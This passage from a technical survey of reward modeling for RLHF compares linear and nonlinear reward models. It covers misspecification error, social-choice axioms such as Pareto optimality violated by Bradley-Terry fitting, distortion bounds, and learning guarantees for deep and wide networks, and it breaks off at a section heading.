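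In the detail example, the linear model's accuracy tends to 65%, while the true reward would reach 88%. If a population instead preferred detailed answers on every prompt, by a reward gap of 0.63, a linear model trained on its comparisons would have the same weight and the same 65% accuracy. But that model would match the true reward exactly, and its policy would lose nothing, whereas the policy in the detail example loses 0.6.

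Someone who knew which distinction to look for could tell these cases apart by checking the predictions separately for each kind of prompt. A more general test is to collect several labels per pair to estimate the noise, then track the average logistic loss on new pairs as the training data grows. In the detail example, that loss tends to 0.65 for the linear model, against 0.37 for the true reward, and the difference of 0.28 is due to misspecification alone. With d features and n comparisons, sampling error adds roughly d/(2n) to the loss when the model is correct. This is only 0.02 for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, so a large misspecification error should be visible at that scale.

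The nearest published experiments, by Yao and colleagues, tested the effect of an ℓ1 penalty on reward models trained with a frozen backbone and with full fine-tuning. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3% with a frozen backbone and by 0.9% with full fine-tuning. Since a penalty on the head's weights can't expand the set of rewards the model can express, the gain with frozen features almost certainly comes from reducing sampling error. This suggests that sampling error matters a good deal with a few thousand comparisons, but the experiments don't measure misspecification error.

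Liu and colleagues also trained a linear head on the 3,072 frozen features of Gemma, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 5,000 labels from a dataset of conversations. When their method chose the pairs and labelers in batches of 50, accuracy was 91% on the easy part of a chat benchmark and between 56% and 63% on code in six programming languages. Accuracy may be lower on code because code quality is not linear in the frozen features. But 5,000 labels are also few for 3,072 weights, and the conversations may contain little information about code.

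A reward model's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well the policy will perform. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear head on a vision-language model's frozen features, trained on comparisons with perturbed captions, makes a strong reward model. But higher preference accuracy did not always lead to better best-of-n selection, and the head learned different signals from different comparisons. Retraining the head on verified outputs of the policy improved its choice of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. With enough data, a head that could represent the true reward would not face this trade-off, so the trade-off may indicate misspecification, though poor coverage could also cause it.

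## Impossibility results for linear rewards and which of them carry over

The theory of linear rewards includes guarantees, lower bounds and proofs that certain kinds of learner fail. How far each result applies to deep reward models depends on whether its proof assumes a linear true reward, a linear learner or both.

### Guarantees, lower bounds and failures of a learner

A guarantee proved for linear rewards does not extend to other rewards. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and people compare only the first two. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, these comparisons determine the reward's single weight, and a learner that assumes a linear reward correctly picks the third response. If people prefer a moderate amount of the feature, so that the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the comparisons look the same. The learner again picks the third response, whose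 reward is now 1 less than that of the best response.

A lower bound on the worst-case error of any method still holds when the set of possible rewards is enlarged. Suppose one of two responses has a reward 0.2 higher, and the learner must find out which from comparisons that the better response wins with probability 0.55. After 25 comparisons, going with the majority is wrong 31% of the time, and no method has a lower worst-case error. If nonlinear rewards are also possible, either response could still be the better one by 0.2, so the worst-case error can't fall. The lower bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Scheid and colleagues therefore hold for any class of rewards that contains the linear ones used in their proofs. They may not hold for a class that excludes some of those rewards, and Yao and colleagues get below d/n by restricting the weights to be sparse.

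A learner that fails when confined to linear functions may succeed with a richer class. Suppose people compare all three pairs in the first example, with true rewards 0, 1 and 0. The second response beats the first as often as it beats the third, so the best weight is zero, and the linear learner scores all three responses equally however much data it gets. The same data are enough for a learner with the extra feature x² to find the reward 2x − x², which is exactly right.

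Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that when the feature vectors of three candidates lie on a line, a linear reward can rank the candidates in only two of the six possible orders. They also prove that a linear reward can produce every order if there are at most d + 1 candidates and their feature vectors are in general position. In the example, adding x² as a feature moves the three points off the line, so a linear reward can then rank them in any order.

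### Voters with linear rewards

Several proofs that linear learners can fail come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of this theory for reward models, called *linear social choice*. Ge and colleagues assume that people disagree because they have different values, whereas the theorems on sampling error assume a single true reward that people report with noise.

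In their model, each prompt-response pair is a *candidate* with a known feature vector. Each person is a *voter* with a weight vector of their own, and ranks all the candidates by the resulting linear reward. The learner sees the rankings but not the weights, and must output one linear reward for everybody. A *loss-based rule* picks the θ that minimises

$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big),$$

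where n with the subscript a ≻ b is the number of voters who rank a above b. With ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^z), this is Bradley-Terry fitting. Since every voter ranks every candidate, there is no sampling error.

Ge and colleagues judge the output only by the ranking it produces, and they test two axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every voter ranks a above b, the output ranks a above b.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the output is that ranking.

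A linear reward that satisfies Pareto optimality always exists in this model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the fact that a weighted sum of the voters' rewards is linear in the same features. If every voter's reward is higher for one response than for another, the weighted sum is higher too. So when a rule violates Pareto optimality here, the reason can't be that no linear reward satisfies it.

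### How Bradley-Terry fitting overrules a unanimous vote

Ge and colleagues start with three candidates, a, b and c. Two-thirds of the voters have weights (1, 1), and the rest have weights (−1, 0). The last row of the table is another response, which nobody has ranked.

| Candidate | Features | Reward for the majority | Reward for the minority | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
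| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unranked response | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

The majority ranks a above b above c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Each pair therefore splits two to one, and the rankings do not show that the majority's gap between b and c is twice its gap between a and b. Because the splits are identical, the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The only linear reward that gives this fit here has weights of about (0.47, 0), so it ignores the second feature.

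The fitted reward puts all three ranked candidates in the majority's order, so it has not violated either axiom so far. But it gives the unranked response a lower reward than c, even though everyone would prefer that response to c.

To turn this into a violation on the ranked candidates, Ge and colleagues add a near copy of each one. They shift the copies of a and b by (−ε, 0) and the copy of c, called c′, by (−ε, δε). When ε is tiny, each old comparison effectively appears four times, and the comparisons between a candidate and its own copy add almost the same loss whatever the weights. The fitted weights therefore stay close to (0.47, 0). With δ = 2, every voter ranks c′ above c, but the fitted reward of c′ is about −0.47ε and that of c is zero. Ranking this pair correctly would barely reduce the loss, and changing the weights enough to do so would disturb the even spacing of the other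 candidates. Pairwise majority consistency also requires the majority's ranking, so this pair violates both axioms.

The theorem covers any loss ℓ that takes values below ℓ(0) and is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. This includes the exponential and hinge losses. The printed proof contains a small error, which Nasipuri and colleagues describe as correctable. The proof takes δ < 1, so voters with weights (1, 1) would prefer c to c′. Giving the majority the weights (1, 2/δ) instead fixes the proof for every loss the theorem covers.

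*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation of the example with δ = 2. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, linear Bradley-Terry fitting violated both axioms in all 30 runs.

Among the ranked candidates the harm is negligible, because c and c′ are almost the same response and each voter loses only about ε if the wrong one is picked. But on new responses, the same weights can be wrong by any amount. A policy trained on this reward would avoid the response at (−1, 2), which is better than c by one point for every voter, and one at (−10, 20), which is better by ten points but gets a fitted reward of −4.7.

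Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on real rankings. They sampled 500 groups of five people, in which each person had ranked the group's four statements, all written by a language model. They embedded the 2,000 statements as 768-dimensional vectors and fitted one linear reward to all the groups in each of two ways. The reward fitted with Bradley-Terry reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which a group was unanimous and 22.7% of the other pairs on which it had a majority. The reward fitted by linear programming, with a penalty for each reversed pair, reversed 0.4% and 1.7% of these pairs, respectively.

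The comparison suggests that most of the reversals come from the fitting rule, since another linear reward had far fewer. However, the reversals were counted on the same rankings used to fit the rewards. Ordering 500 sets of four statements takes about 1,500 comparisons between neighbours, and there is roughly an even chance that some choice of 768 weights satisfies 1,536 arbitrary comparisons. The second reward may therefore have memorised much of the data and could do worse than Bradley-Terry on new statements.

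### Rules that satisfy the axioms

One possible repair, from Ge and colleagues, is to change the loss so that each pair contributes a single term, which penalises disagreement with the majority on that pair. This restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss, but not Pareto optimality. They prove that every rule with a linear output violates Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority. The proof uses voters whose majority ranking no linear reward can produce. The rule must then deviate from that ranking on some pair, and it treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one.

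The positive result is a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the candidates that some linear reward could place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. Checking whether a candidate can take a position means solving a linear program, and ranking m candidates requires at most about m² of these checks. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks first any candidate that a majority ranks first, and a winner still wins if a voter moves it up.

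In the simulation with δ = 2, this rule satisfied Pareto optimality in every run at every sample size. It did not choose a better top candidate than Bradley-Terry fitting, so it improved only the ranking of the other candidates.

The rule is only guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences among the candidates it was given, which is a limitation for reward models. Many different weight vectors can produce the same ranking of those candidates, so the rule can return weights that rank a new response below one that everybody likes less. For instance, with a and c as the only candidates, weights of (1, 0) would be acceptable, and they give the response at (−1, 2) a negative reward. The rule also returns nothing if the voters' unanimous preferences don't fit any linear reward, whereas the linear program of Nasipuri and colleagues still returns an answer.

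### The same fitting without the linear restriction

To see how much of this is due to linearity, one can let each candidate's reward vary independently, as in the one-hot model. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia studied maximum likelihood fitting in that setting for a wide class of choice models that includes Bradley-Terry. They prove a form of Pareto optimality. If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and also does better than b against every other candidate, then the fitted reward of a is at least that of b.

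In the proof, if the best fit gave b the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the data more probable, so that fit couldn't have been the best. Pareto optimality fails for linear rewards because they don't allow this swap. The weights that exchange the rewards of c and c′ also change the rewards of a and b.

Linearity does not cause the failure of pairwise majority consistency. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. A majority therefore prefers blue to each of the other colours. When people compare every pair equally often, free Bradley-Terry rewards rank the candidates by total wins, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green,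 so red comes first even though a majority prefers blue.

Noothigattu and colleagues also estimated how often this happens. They sampled win rates for three candidates uniformly from cases where the majorities form a consistent ranking, and Bradley-Terry fitting produced a different ranking in 16.6% of those cases.

| Rule and axiom | Free rewards | Linear rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, Pareto optimality | Satisfied if all pairs are compared equally often | Can fail |
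| Bradley-Terry, pairwise majority consistency | Can fail | Can fail |
| Majority directions only, Pareto optimality | Copeland satisfies it | Every rule fails |
| Majority directions only, pairwise majority consistency | Copeland satisfies it | The majority loss satisfies it |

There are also disagreements that no reward model, linear or not, can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. The log odds around this cycle add up to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08, but reward differences around any cycle add up to zero. A group can produce such a cycle even if each person in it is consistent.

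If a richer feature map contains the coarser features, it can't make the best achievable fit worse, because any reward built on the coarser features is still available. This holds even when the richer map distinguishes responses whose comparisons form cycles, which Dong and colleagues conclude is a drawback. Where a richer map did worse in their experiments, the likely causes are limited data and restrictions on the reward.

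### Whether this makes RLHF practice flawed

Ge and colleagues justify the linear learner in a footnote, arguing that a reward model is an embedding φ followed by a linear layer, so it is linear once φ is fixed. They infer from the failure of Bradley-Terry fitting that "the prevailing practice of RLHF is flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a summary of a conference talk, repeats this conclusion but first limits the theorem to cases where "the goal is to design a linear reward function".

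The theorem assumes linearity in two places, and only one of them is a problem for this inference. The assumption that voters have linear rewards makes the result stronger. An axiom has to hold for every possible set of voters, so a rule that fails when voters have linear rewards also fails when more complicated rewards are allowed. Assuming complete rankings also makes the result stronger, because they give the learner more information than developers normally have, as Ge and colleagues point out.

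The theorem's linear learner matches training only the head on a frozen backbone, but in most reward models the backbone changes too. Once training has converged, the head is still the best linear reward for the final features, but the theorem only establishes that some feature vectors lead to violations. Training adjusts the features to reduce the same loss, and a network flexible enough to give each training response its own reward can reach the free Bradley-Terry fit. If all pairs were compared equally often, that fit respects every unanimous preference in the data.

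The inference therefore holds for pairwise majority consistency, which Bradley-Terry fitting violates with or without linearity, though it is debatable whether a reward model should satisfy it. For Pareto optimality, the theorem establishes the flaw only in models with fixed features. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods.

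### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether a more expressive learner solves the problem. They also reinterpret the voters as written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which some developers have people or models use to compare responses. This makes Pareto optimality more relevant, because a handful of principles will often agree on a pair of responses, while hundreds of people almost never do. It also makes linear voters a little more plausible, if the linear representation hypothesis holds for such concepts.

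They find that no polynomial reward of a fixed degree is expressive enough for every dataset. The simplest case of their construction has degree 1 and four responses. Two-thirds of the votes go to a principle that values only the first feature, and one-third to one that values only the second.

| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | (0.001, 0.001) | about −0.002 |
| c₁ | (0, 0) | 0 |
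| c₂ | (1.52, −2.04) | about 0.52 |
| c₃ | (1.88, −2.75) | about 0.88 |

Both principles rank c₀ above c₁, and they disagree on every other pair. As the distance between c₀ and c₁ shrinks, the fitted weights approach (−1, −1), so any response that is better on both principles gets a lower reward. This happens because a gain on the first principle nearly always comes with a larger loss on the second in these data. The fit has to reward moves that the first principle favours, and negative weights on both features do that. The one pair on which the principles agree is too close together to affect the weights much. If the distance between c₀ and c₁ were ten times as large, it would pull the weights a good part of the way back towards zero.

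For polynomial rewards of degree k, Hollender and Kraiczy place k + 1 responses on each of k parallel lines, at positions where the reward −x − y gives the best possible fit. They prove that no other polynomial of degree k fits equally well, using the fact that such a polynomial is zero on a whole line if it is zero at k + 1 points of that line. The extra flexibility doesn't help near c₀ and c₁, and the pair is still ranked in the wrong order.

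They prove a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, provided the parameters have a suitable finite limit. This theorem covers only Pareto optimality, while the polynomial theorem covers both axioms.

For polynomials of degree 10 in two features, which have 66 coefficients, the construction uses 112 responses. For a network with 10 hidden units, which has 41 parameters, it uses 1,683. Both proofs fix the reward class first and then build a dataset too large for it to fit freely. Developers are in the opposite position, with billions of parameters and perhaps 100,000 comparisons. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee for any of these classes, but they give little reason to expect violations on a large model's training data.

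Both theorems also keep the embedding fixed. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks on frozen embeddings and to transformers of any fixed architecture. Even if they are right, the same question about dataset size would remain.

### Comparisons that restore Pareto optimality

In the examples where fitting fails, the data contain almost no comparisons in the directions on which the voters agree. Hollender and Kraiczy show that for linear rewards, this problem disappears if the feature differences of the compared pairs all have length 1 and are spread uniformly over all directions. Any loss-based rule with a convex, nondecreasing loss that is bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero then satisfies Pareto optimality, as long as at least two voters have different directions.

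This holds for new responses as well as compared ones. If every voter prefers a move in direction x, the fitted reward also increases in that direction, even if nobody compared two responses that differ in exactly that way.

The proof relies on the data being distributed the same way in every direction. The loss on one voter's comparisons then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's weights, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose θ gives a negative reward to some direction x that every voter likes. Rotating θ towards x without changing its length can then reduce its angle to every voter's weights at once. This lowers the loss for every voter, so θ did not minimize the total loss.

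The guarantee also holds if the lengths vary, as long as they are bounded and have the same distribution in every direction and for every voter. It can fail if the lengths depend on the direction. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample, whose proof GPT-6 completed, in which the directions are uniform but comparisons are slightly longer along one axis than along the other. Two voters with nearly opposite preferences are then enough for a violation. According to the conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, uniform coverage of the embedding space would recover "the axiomatic guarantees". The revision of November 2026 adds the condition on length and limits the guarantee to Pareto optimality.

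Pairwise majority consistency fails even with ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. With two voters, this property would require the output to jump from one voter's direction to the other's as soon as the vote share crosses 50%, whereas the output of Bradley-Terry fitting moves gradually between the two directions.

A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each feature difference before computing the loss. Uniform directions are much harder to get. With 4,096 dimensions, each would have to account for 1/4,096 of the variation between compared responses. There may be no pairs of real responses that differ mainly in some of those directions, and reweighting can't create such pairs. The theorem also assumes infinite data, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would approximate that case closely enough.

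### How much welfare a ranking can lose

The axioms cover whether a rule orders a pair correctly, but not how much people lose when it doesn't. *Distortion* measures this loss as the total utility of the best candidate divided by that of the candidate the rule picks, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings.

Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B, and each voter's two utilities add up to 1. Fifty-one voters slightly prefer A, with utilities of almost exactly 0.5 for both options. The other 49 have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. Majority rule picks A, which has a total utility of about 25.5, while B has about 74.5, or 2.9 times as much.

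*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) gives the first bounds on distortion for linear utilities. It assumes that each candidate's feature vector and each voter's weight vector have nonnegative entries that sum to 1. It also assumes that each voter's weights are a nonnegative combination of the candidates' features, which ensures that every voter values at least one candidate. The table compares the growth of these bounds with that of earlier results that use no features, where m is the number of candidates and d is the number of features.

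| Assumption about utilities | Best rule without randomness | Best rule with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that they aren't negative | Unbounded | Choosing at random, with many voters |
| Each voter's utilities add up to 1 | m² | √m |
| Linear, features known to the rule | Between d² and d³ | √d |
| Linear, features unknown to the rule | No bound known | At most d |

The d³ bound comes from a simple voting rule. The rule shortlists the candidate with the highest value on each feature, which gives at most d candidates, and then picks the one that is the favourite of the most voters. Every voter has a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the candidate shortlisted for that feature has a value of at least 1/d on it, so each voter's favourite on the shortlist is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of the voters, so its average utility is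 at least 1/d³, and no candidate's average can exceed 1.

The lower bounds in the linear rows follow from the row above them. With d candidates and one-hot features, linear utilities can be any utilities that add up to 1, so any impossibility result for that case also applies to linear utilities in general. The lower bounds also hold for any larger class that includes these utilities, but the upper bounds hold only if utilities are linear.

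Linearity helps when there are far more candidates than features, as there are among all possible responses to a prompt. Adding near copies of a response increases the number of candidates, m, but not the number of features, d, so the linear bounds don't get worse. But the bounds are weak at the scale of a language model. With d = 4,096, the best randomised rule guarantees 1/128 of the highest possible welfare, and no rule without randomness can guarantee more than about one part in 17 million, up to a constant. With only four responses to choose from, picking one at random guarantees a quarter. The bounds also assume that features have no negative entries, but the hidden vectors of language models do.

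Real preferences may lead to much less distortion than the worst case. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik also designed algorithms that find the rule with the lowest distortion for a given set of rankings, and tested them on film ratings and opinions about abortion. For film ratings they used samples of 100 voters and 25 films. The distortion fell as they increased the number of features, although the theoretical lower bound rises with the number of features.

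## Theories that drop the linear assumption

A linear reward generalises to new responses through its shared weights, so a theory that drops linearity needs another restriction. Theorists have limited how sharply the reward curves, how many functions the learner considers, how rough the reward can be and how many directions it depends on. Some of these theories still use a linear model, but with different features.

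### Rewards with bounded curvature

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters θ. They assume that the reward, its gradient and its second derivative with respect to θ never exceed α₀, α₁ and α₂ in size. Σ now averages over the gradients of the reward gaps at the true parameters, which for a linear reward are just the feature differences. With probability at least 1 − δ,

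$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\Big(\lambda+\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B\Big)B^2},$$

where γ has the same form as before, with α₀ in place of LB.

For a linear reward, α₂ is zero and the bound is the same as the old one. For any other reward, the terms with α₂ do not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. If α₀, α₁, B and C are all 1, then 1/γ is about 9.5, and a curvature of α₂ = 0.1 leaves an error of about 1.0. Two rewards can differ by at most 2 in this case. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to make the error shrink to zero when α₂ is positive.

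Some of this leftover error can be real. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimise the loss when data are unlimited, but other parameters may minimise it too. In the two-parameter network r = a·b·x, the parameters (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same reward for every x, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The rest of the error comes from a loose step in the proof. The loss's curvature includes a term that is zero for linear rewards. This term is the average, over comparisons, of the prediction error times the second derivative of the reward gap. The proof replaces the average with its largest possible size, even though the prediction errors near the true parameters are mostly label noise and cancel out.

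Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this cancellation. They assume that the second derivative also changes smoothly with θ. The error x then satisfies a quadratic inequality, a₂x² − a₁x + a₀ ≥ 0, in which a₀ is of order √(d/n). The inequality holds when x is either at most about a₀/a₁ or large, and a strict limit on the length of θ rules out the large values. The error therefore shrinks at the same rate as in the linear case. A second version of the bound uses the learned parameters in place of the true ones, so a developer could compute it.

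The bound requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ to be positive, which means that every direction in parameter space must change some reward gap in the data. Chen and colleagues say that the bound gives no guarantee when this eigenvalue is zero. For a large reward model, it is always zero. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons covers at most 100,000 directions, and the model may have 8 billion parameters. More data wouldn't be enough, because some directions in a transformer never affect the reward. For example, one can double the value matrix of an attention head and halve its output matrix without changing any score. Chen and colleagues present their result as free of restrictions on the complexity of the reward class, but the limit on θ is such a restriction, and it gets stricter as the number of parameters grows.

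The bound may still be useful for choosing which data to collect for a small model. Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter reward network on comparisons from a simulated running robot, labelled using the simulator's own reward. After 100 comparisons, the network ordered 73.4% of 10,000 pairs correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%.

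### Counting functions instead of features

If different parameters can give the same reward, it makes more sense to measure the error in the reward itself. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) do this in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which allows any class of reward functions that contains the true one. The paper replaces d with a measure of the class's complexity, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class closely. This is at most log M for a class of M functions, and it is proportional to d, up to a logarithmic factor, for a linear class.

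They also need a new definition of coverage, because there is no longer a fixed matrix Σ. Their coefficient is the largest ratio, over all functions in the class, between the average error on the best policy's responses and the root-mean-square error on the compared responses. The suboptimality of a pessimistic policy is then of order

$$C_{\text{coverage}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity}}{n}} .$$

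Chen and colleagues object that nobody can compute this coefficient, because it depends on the true reward and on a search through the whole class.

Another problem is that the complexity can be very high for large networks. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so its complexity is at most about 89 billion. Dividing that by 100,000 comparisons and taking the square root gives about 940. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is correct but uninformative.

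A tighter count might give a much smaller number, but the bound would still be uninformative if it had to hold for every function in the class. A network large enough to fit 100,000 coin-flip labels perfectly can also represent functions that get every training comparison right and do no better than chance on new ones. A bound for the whole class has to allow for those functions, even if training on real labels never produces one. An informative bound would have to use something about the true reward or about how training chooses among functions.

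### Smooth rewards and deep networks

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the true reward is smooth. In their model, a prompt is a point in a d-dimensional cube, the set of possible responses is finite, and the reward of each response has roughly s bounded derivatives with respect to the prompt. The network's depth grows with the amount of data so that its approximation error shrinks along with its sampling error, and no network has to represent the reward exactly. The squared error in the rewards is then at most of order n^(−s/(d+2s)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the sample size. This bound holds for every n, not only in the limit.

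*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) proves a similar result in a setting closer to language models. A known embedding maps each prompt and response to a point in the cube, and the true reward is an unknown smooth function of that point. The features are still known and fixed, but the reward need not be linear in them. Because the reward depends on the embedding, the result applies to responses that nobody has compared, which matters because most datasets compare each response only once. The theorem requires a sparse network with no weight larger than 1 and training that brings the loss close to its global minimum.

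Neither theorem requires a linear reward, but the amount of data needed grows extremely quickly with d. The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must increase to halve the bound on the error in the rewards, for s = 2 and ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Theory | d = 10 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 4 | 4 |
| Luo and colleagues | 16,384 | about 10^1234 |
| Sun and colleagues, best case | 128 | about 10^617 |

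A linear reward has only d unknown numbers, but a smooth reward can vary independently in every small region of the cube, and the number of regions is exponential in d. The bounds could be much better if hidden vectors from real language models varied in only a few directions, but neither theorem's bound uses such structure.

The guarantee of Luo and colleagues also weakens as the set of responses grows, because it requires people to compare every response with others often enough. They measure this with the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how often people compare each pair. This eigenvalue is in the denominator of the bound and can't exceed 2/(K − 1) for K responses. The bound therefore grows at least in proportion to K, which makes it useless for free text.

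Luo and colleagues also study how errors in the reward affect *regret*, another name for suboptimality. Without further assumptions, they bound the regret by a constant times the squared error to the power 1/3. They improve this bound by assuming a *margin condition*, under which near-ties are rare. Specifically, for some number a between 0 and 1, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given rival with probability below 1/2 + t is at most a constant times t^(a/(1−a)). The power then rises to 1/(3 − 2a), which approaches 1 as a approaches 1. The condition helps because a small reward error can change the policy's choice only when two responses are nearly tied. It is weaker than the minimum gap that Kang assumes, and it would help a linear reward model just as much.

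The improvement is partly due to a weak starting point. When a greedy policy picks the wrong response, it loses at most the sum of the errors in two estimated rewards. The regret is therefore at most √2 times the root-mean-square error, which is proportional to the mean squared error raised to the power 1/2, without any margin condition. Adding the margin condition raises the power to 1/(2 − a), which is better than 1/(3 − 2a) for every a below 1.

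Sun and colleagues' bound, by contrast, improves if people rarely compare responses with very different rewards, because the error in an estimated reward gap is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), as in the linear theory. This condition is compatible with the margin condition, which is about how clearly the best response wins rather than which pairs people label. Both would hold if the best response beat its rivals about 75% of the time.

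Luo and colleagues tested networks of many sizes on 16,384 simulated comparisons with d = 10. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, and it stayed close to its minimum over a wide range of sizes. In a second experiment, they redrew the labels of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with winning probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret increased, which shows the effect of noisy labels but doesn't test the margin condition, because the true reward stayed the same.

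### Very wide networks as linear models

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner choose what to compare. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a context, such as a prompt, picks two of K options and sees which one a person prefers. It uses a neural network to estimate the reward, and picks the option with the highest estimate and another that might be better, given the uncertainty. Verma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

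The reward can be nonlinear in the input, but the proof turns it into a linear one. If the network is wide enough, there are parameters θ_f such that

$$r(x)=\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

for every option that comes up in the T rounds, where h is the network and θ₀ its starting point. The gradients are fixed before the first comparison, so this is a linear reward model in the kernel regime's tangent features. The proof also shows that the trained network stays very close to its own linear approximation.

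Any rewards for the T × K options can be written this way, because Verma and colleagues assume that the options' gradients are linearly independent in the limit of infinite width. A linear function can take any values on linearly independent vectors, as in the one-hot construction. The restriction comes from a constant B, which limits the distance between θ_f and θ₀ and has to stay bounded as T grows. If the rewards were arbitrary values of ±1 and the kernel matrix were the identity, B would be √(2TK), and the regret bound would grow at least as fast as T. So the theory replaces the assumption that the reward is linear in known features with the assumption that it is simple in the tangent features of a particular network.

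An effective dimension, here the logarithm of a determinant, replaces the number of parameters. The average regret vanishes only if this dimension grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds. The network's width must grow at least as fast as T¹⁴, which is 10⁴² for 1,000 rounds, before constants and other factors.

The experiments used networks of width 50 and recomputed the gradient features at the current parameters during training, so the features changed, unlike in the theory. On the rewards 10(x·θ)² and cos(3x·θ), with five-dimensional inputs, the networks did better than models that were linear in the raw inputs. The first reward is linear in φ if φ contains the 15 squares and pairwise products of the inputs, so the linear models probably did worse because of their features.

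Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use the same approach to collect a dataset. Their method also chooses the prompt, looking for the one with the most uncertain pair of responses. They bound the loss on the worst prompt by √(d̃/T), where d̃ is the effective dimension, and report that this improves on earlier linear methods by a factor of about √d̃. The improvement depends on treating the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance as a constant. As in the bound of Li and colleagues, this hides a factor of at least √k when the features span k dimensions.

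### A reward with one hidden direction

Both test rewards in *Neural Dueling Bandits* depend on the input x only through x·θ. If a network could learn the direction θ, the remaining problem would be one-dimensional, and the dependence on d in the table above would mostly disappear. The theory can't show this because the network's features are fixed in it.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a network that finds the direction during training. They represent a prompt and response by a vector x of d independent standard normal numbers. The true reward is f(θ*·x), where θ* is an unknown direction and f is a polynomial with a finite maximum. Statisticians call this a *single-index model*. The learner sees x and a noisy measurement y of its reward. The reward model is a network with two layers and N neurons,

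$$\hat r(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Training has two stages. In the first, the output weights a_j keep their random starting values while gradient descent turns the directions w_j towards θ*, using a new sample at each step. In the second, the directions stay fixed and a regression on new samples fits the output weights, with a penalty on large weights. The second stage is therefore a linear reward model whose features come from the first. Because the second stage uses new samples, the features don't depend on the labels it is fitted to, which avoids one of the problems that full fine-tuning creates for linear theory. Developers, however, normally train both parts on the same comparisons.

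Both stages give more weight to samples with high rewards, using e^(y/β₁) in the first stage and e^(y/β₂) in the simplest version of the second. The weights have the same exponential form as the best policy under a KL penalty, so training concentrates on responses that such a policy would produce. β is often called the *temperature*, and a low temperature means strong optimisation.

### How the network finds the direction

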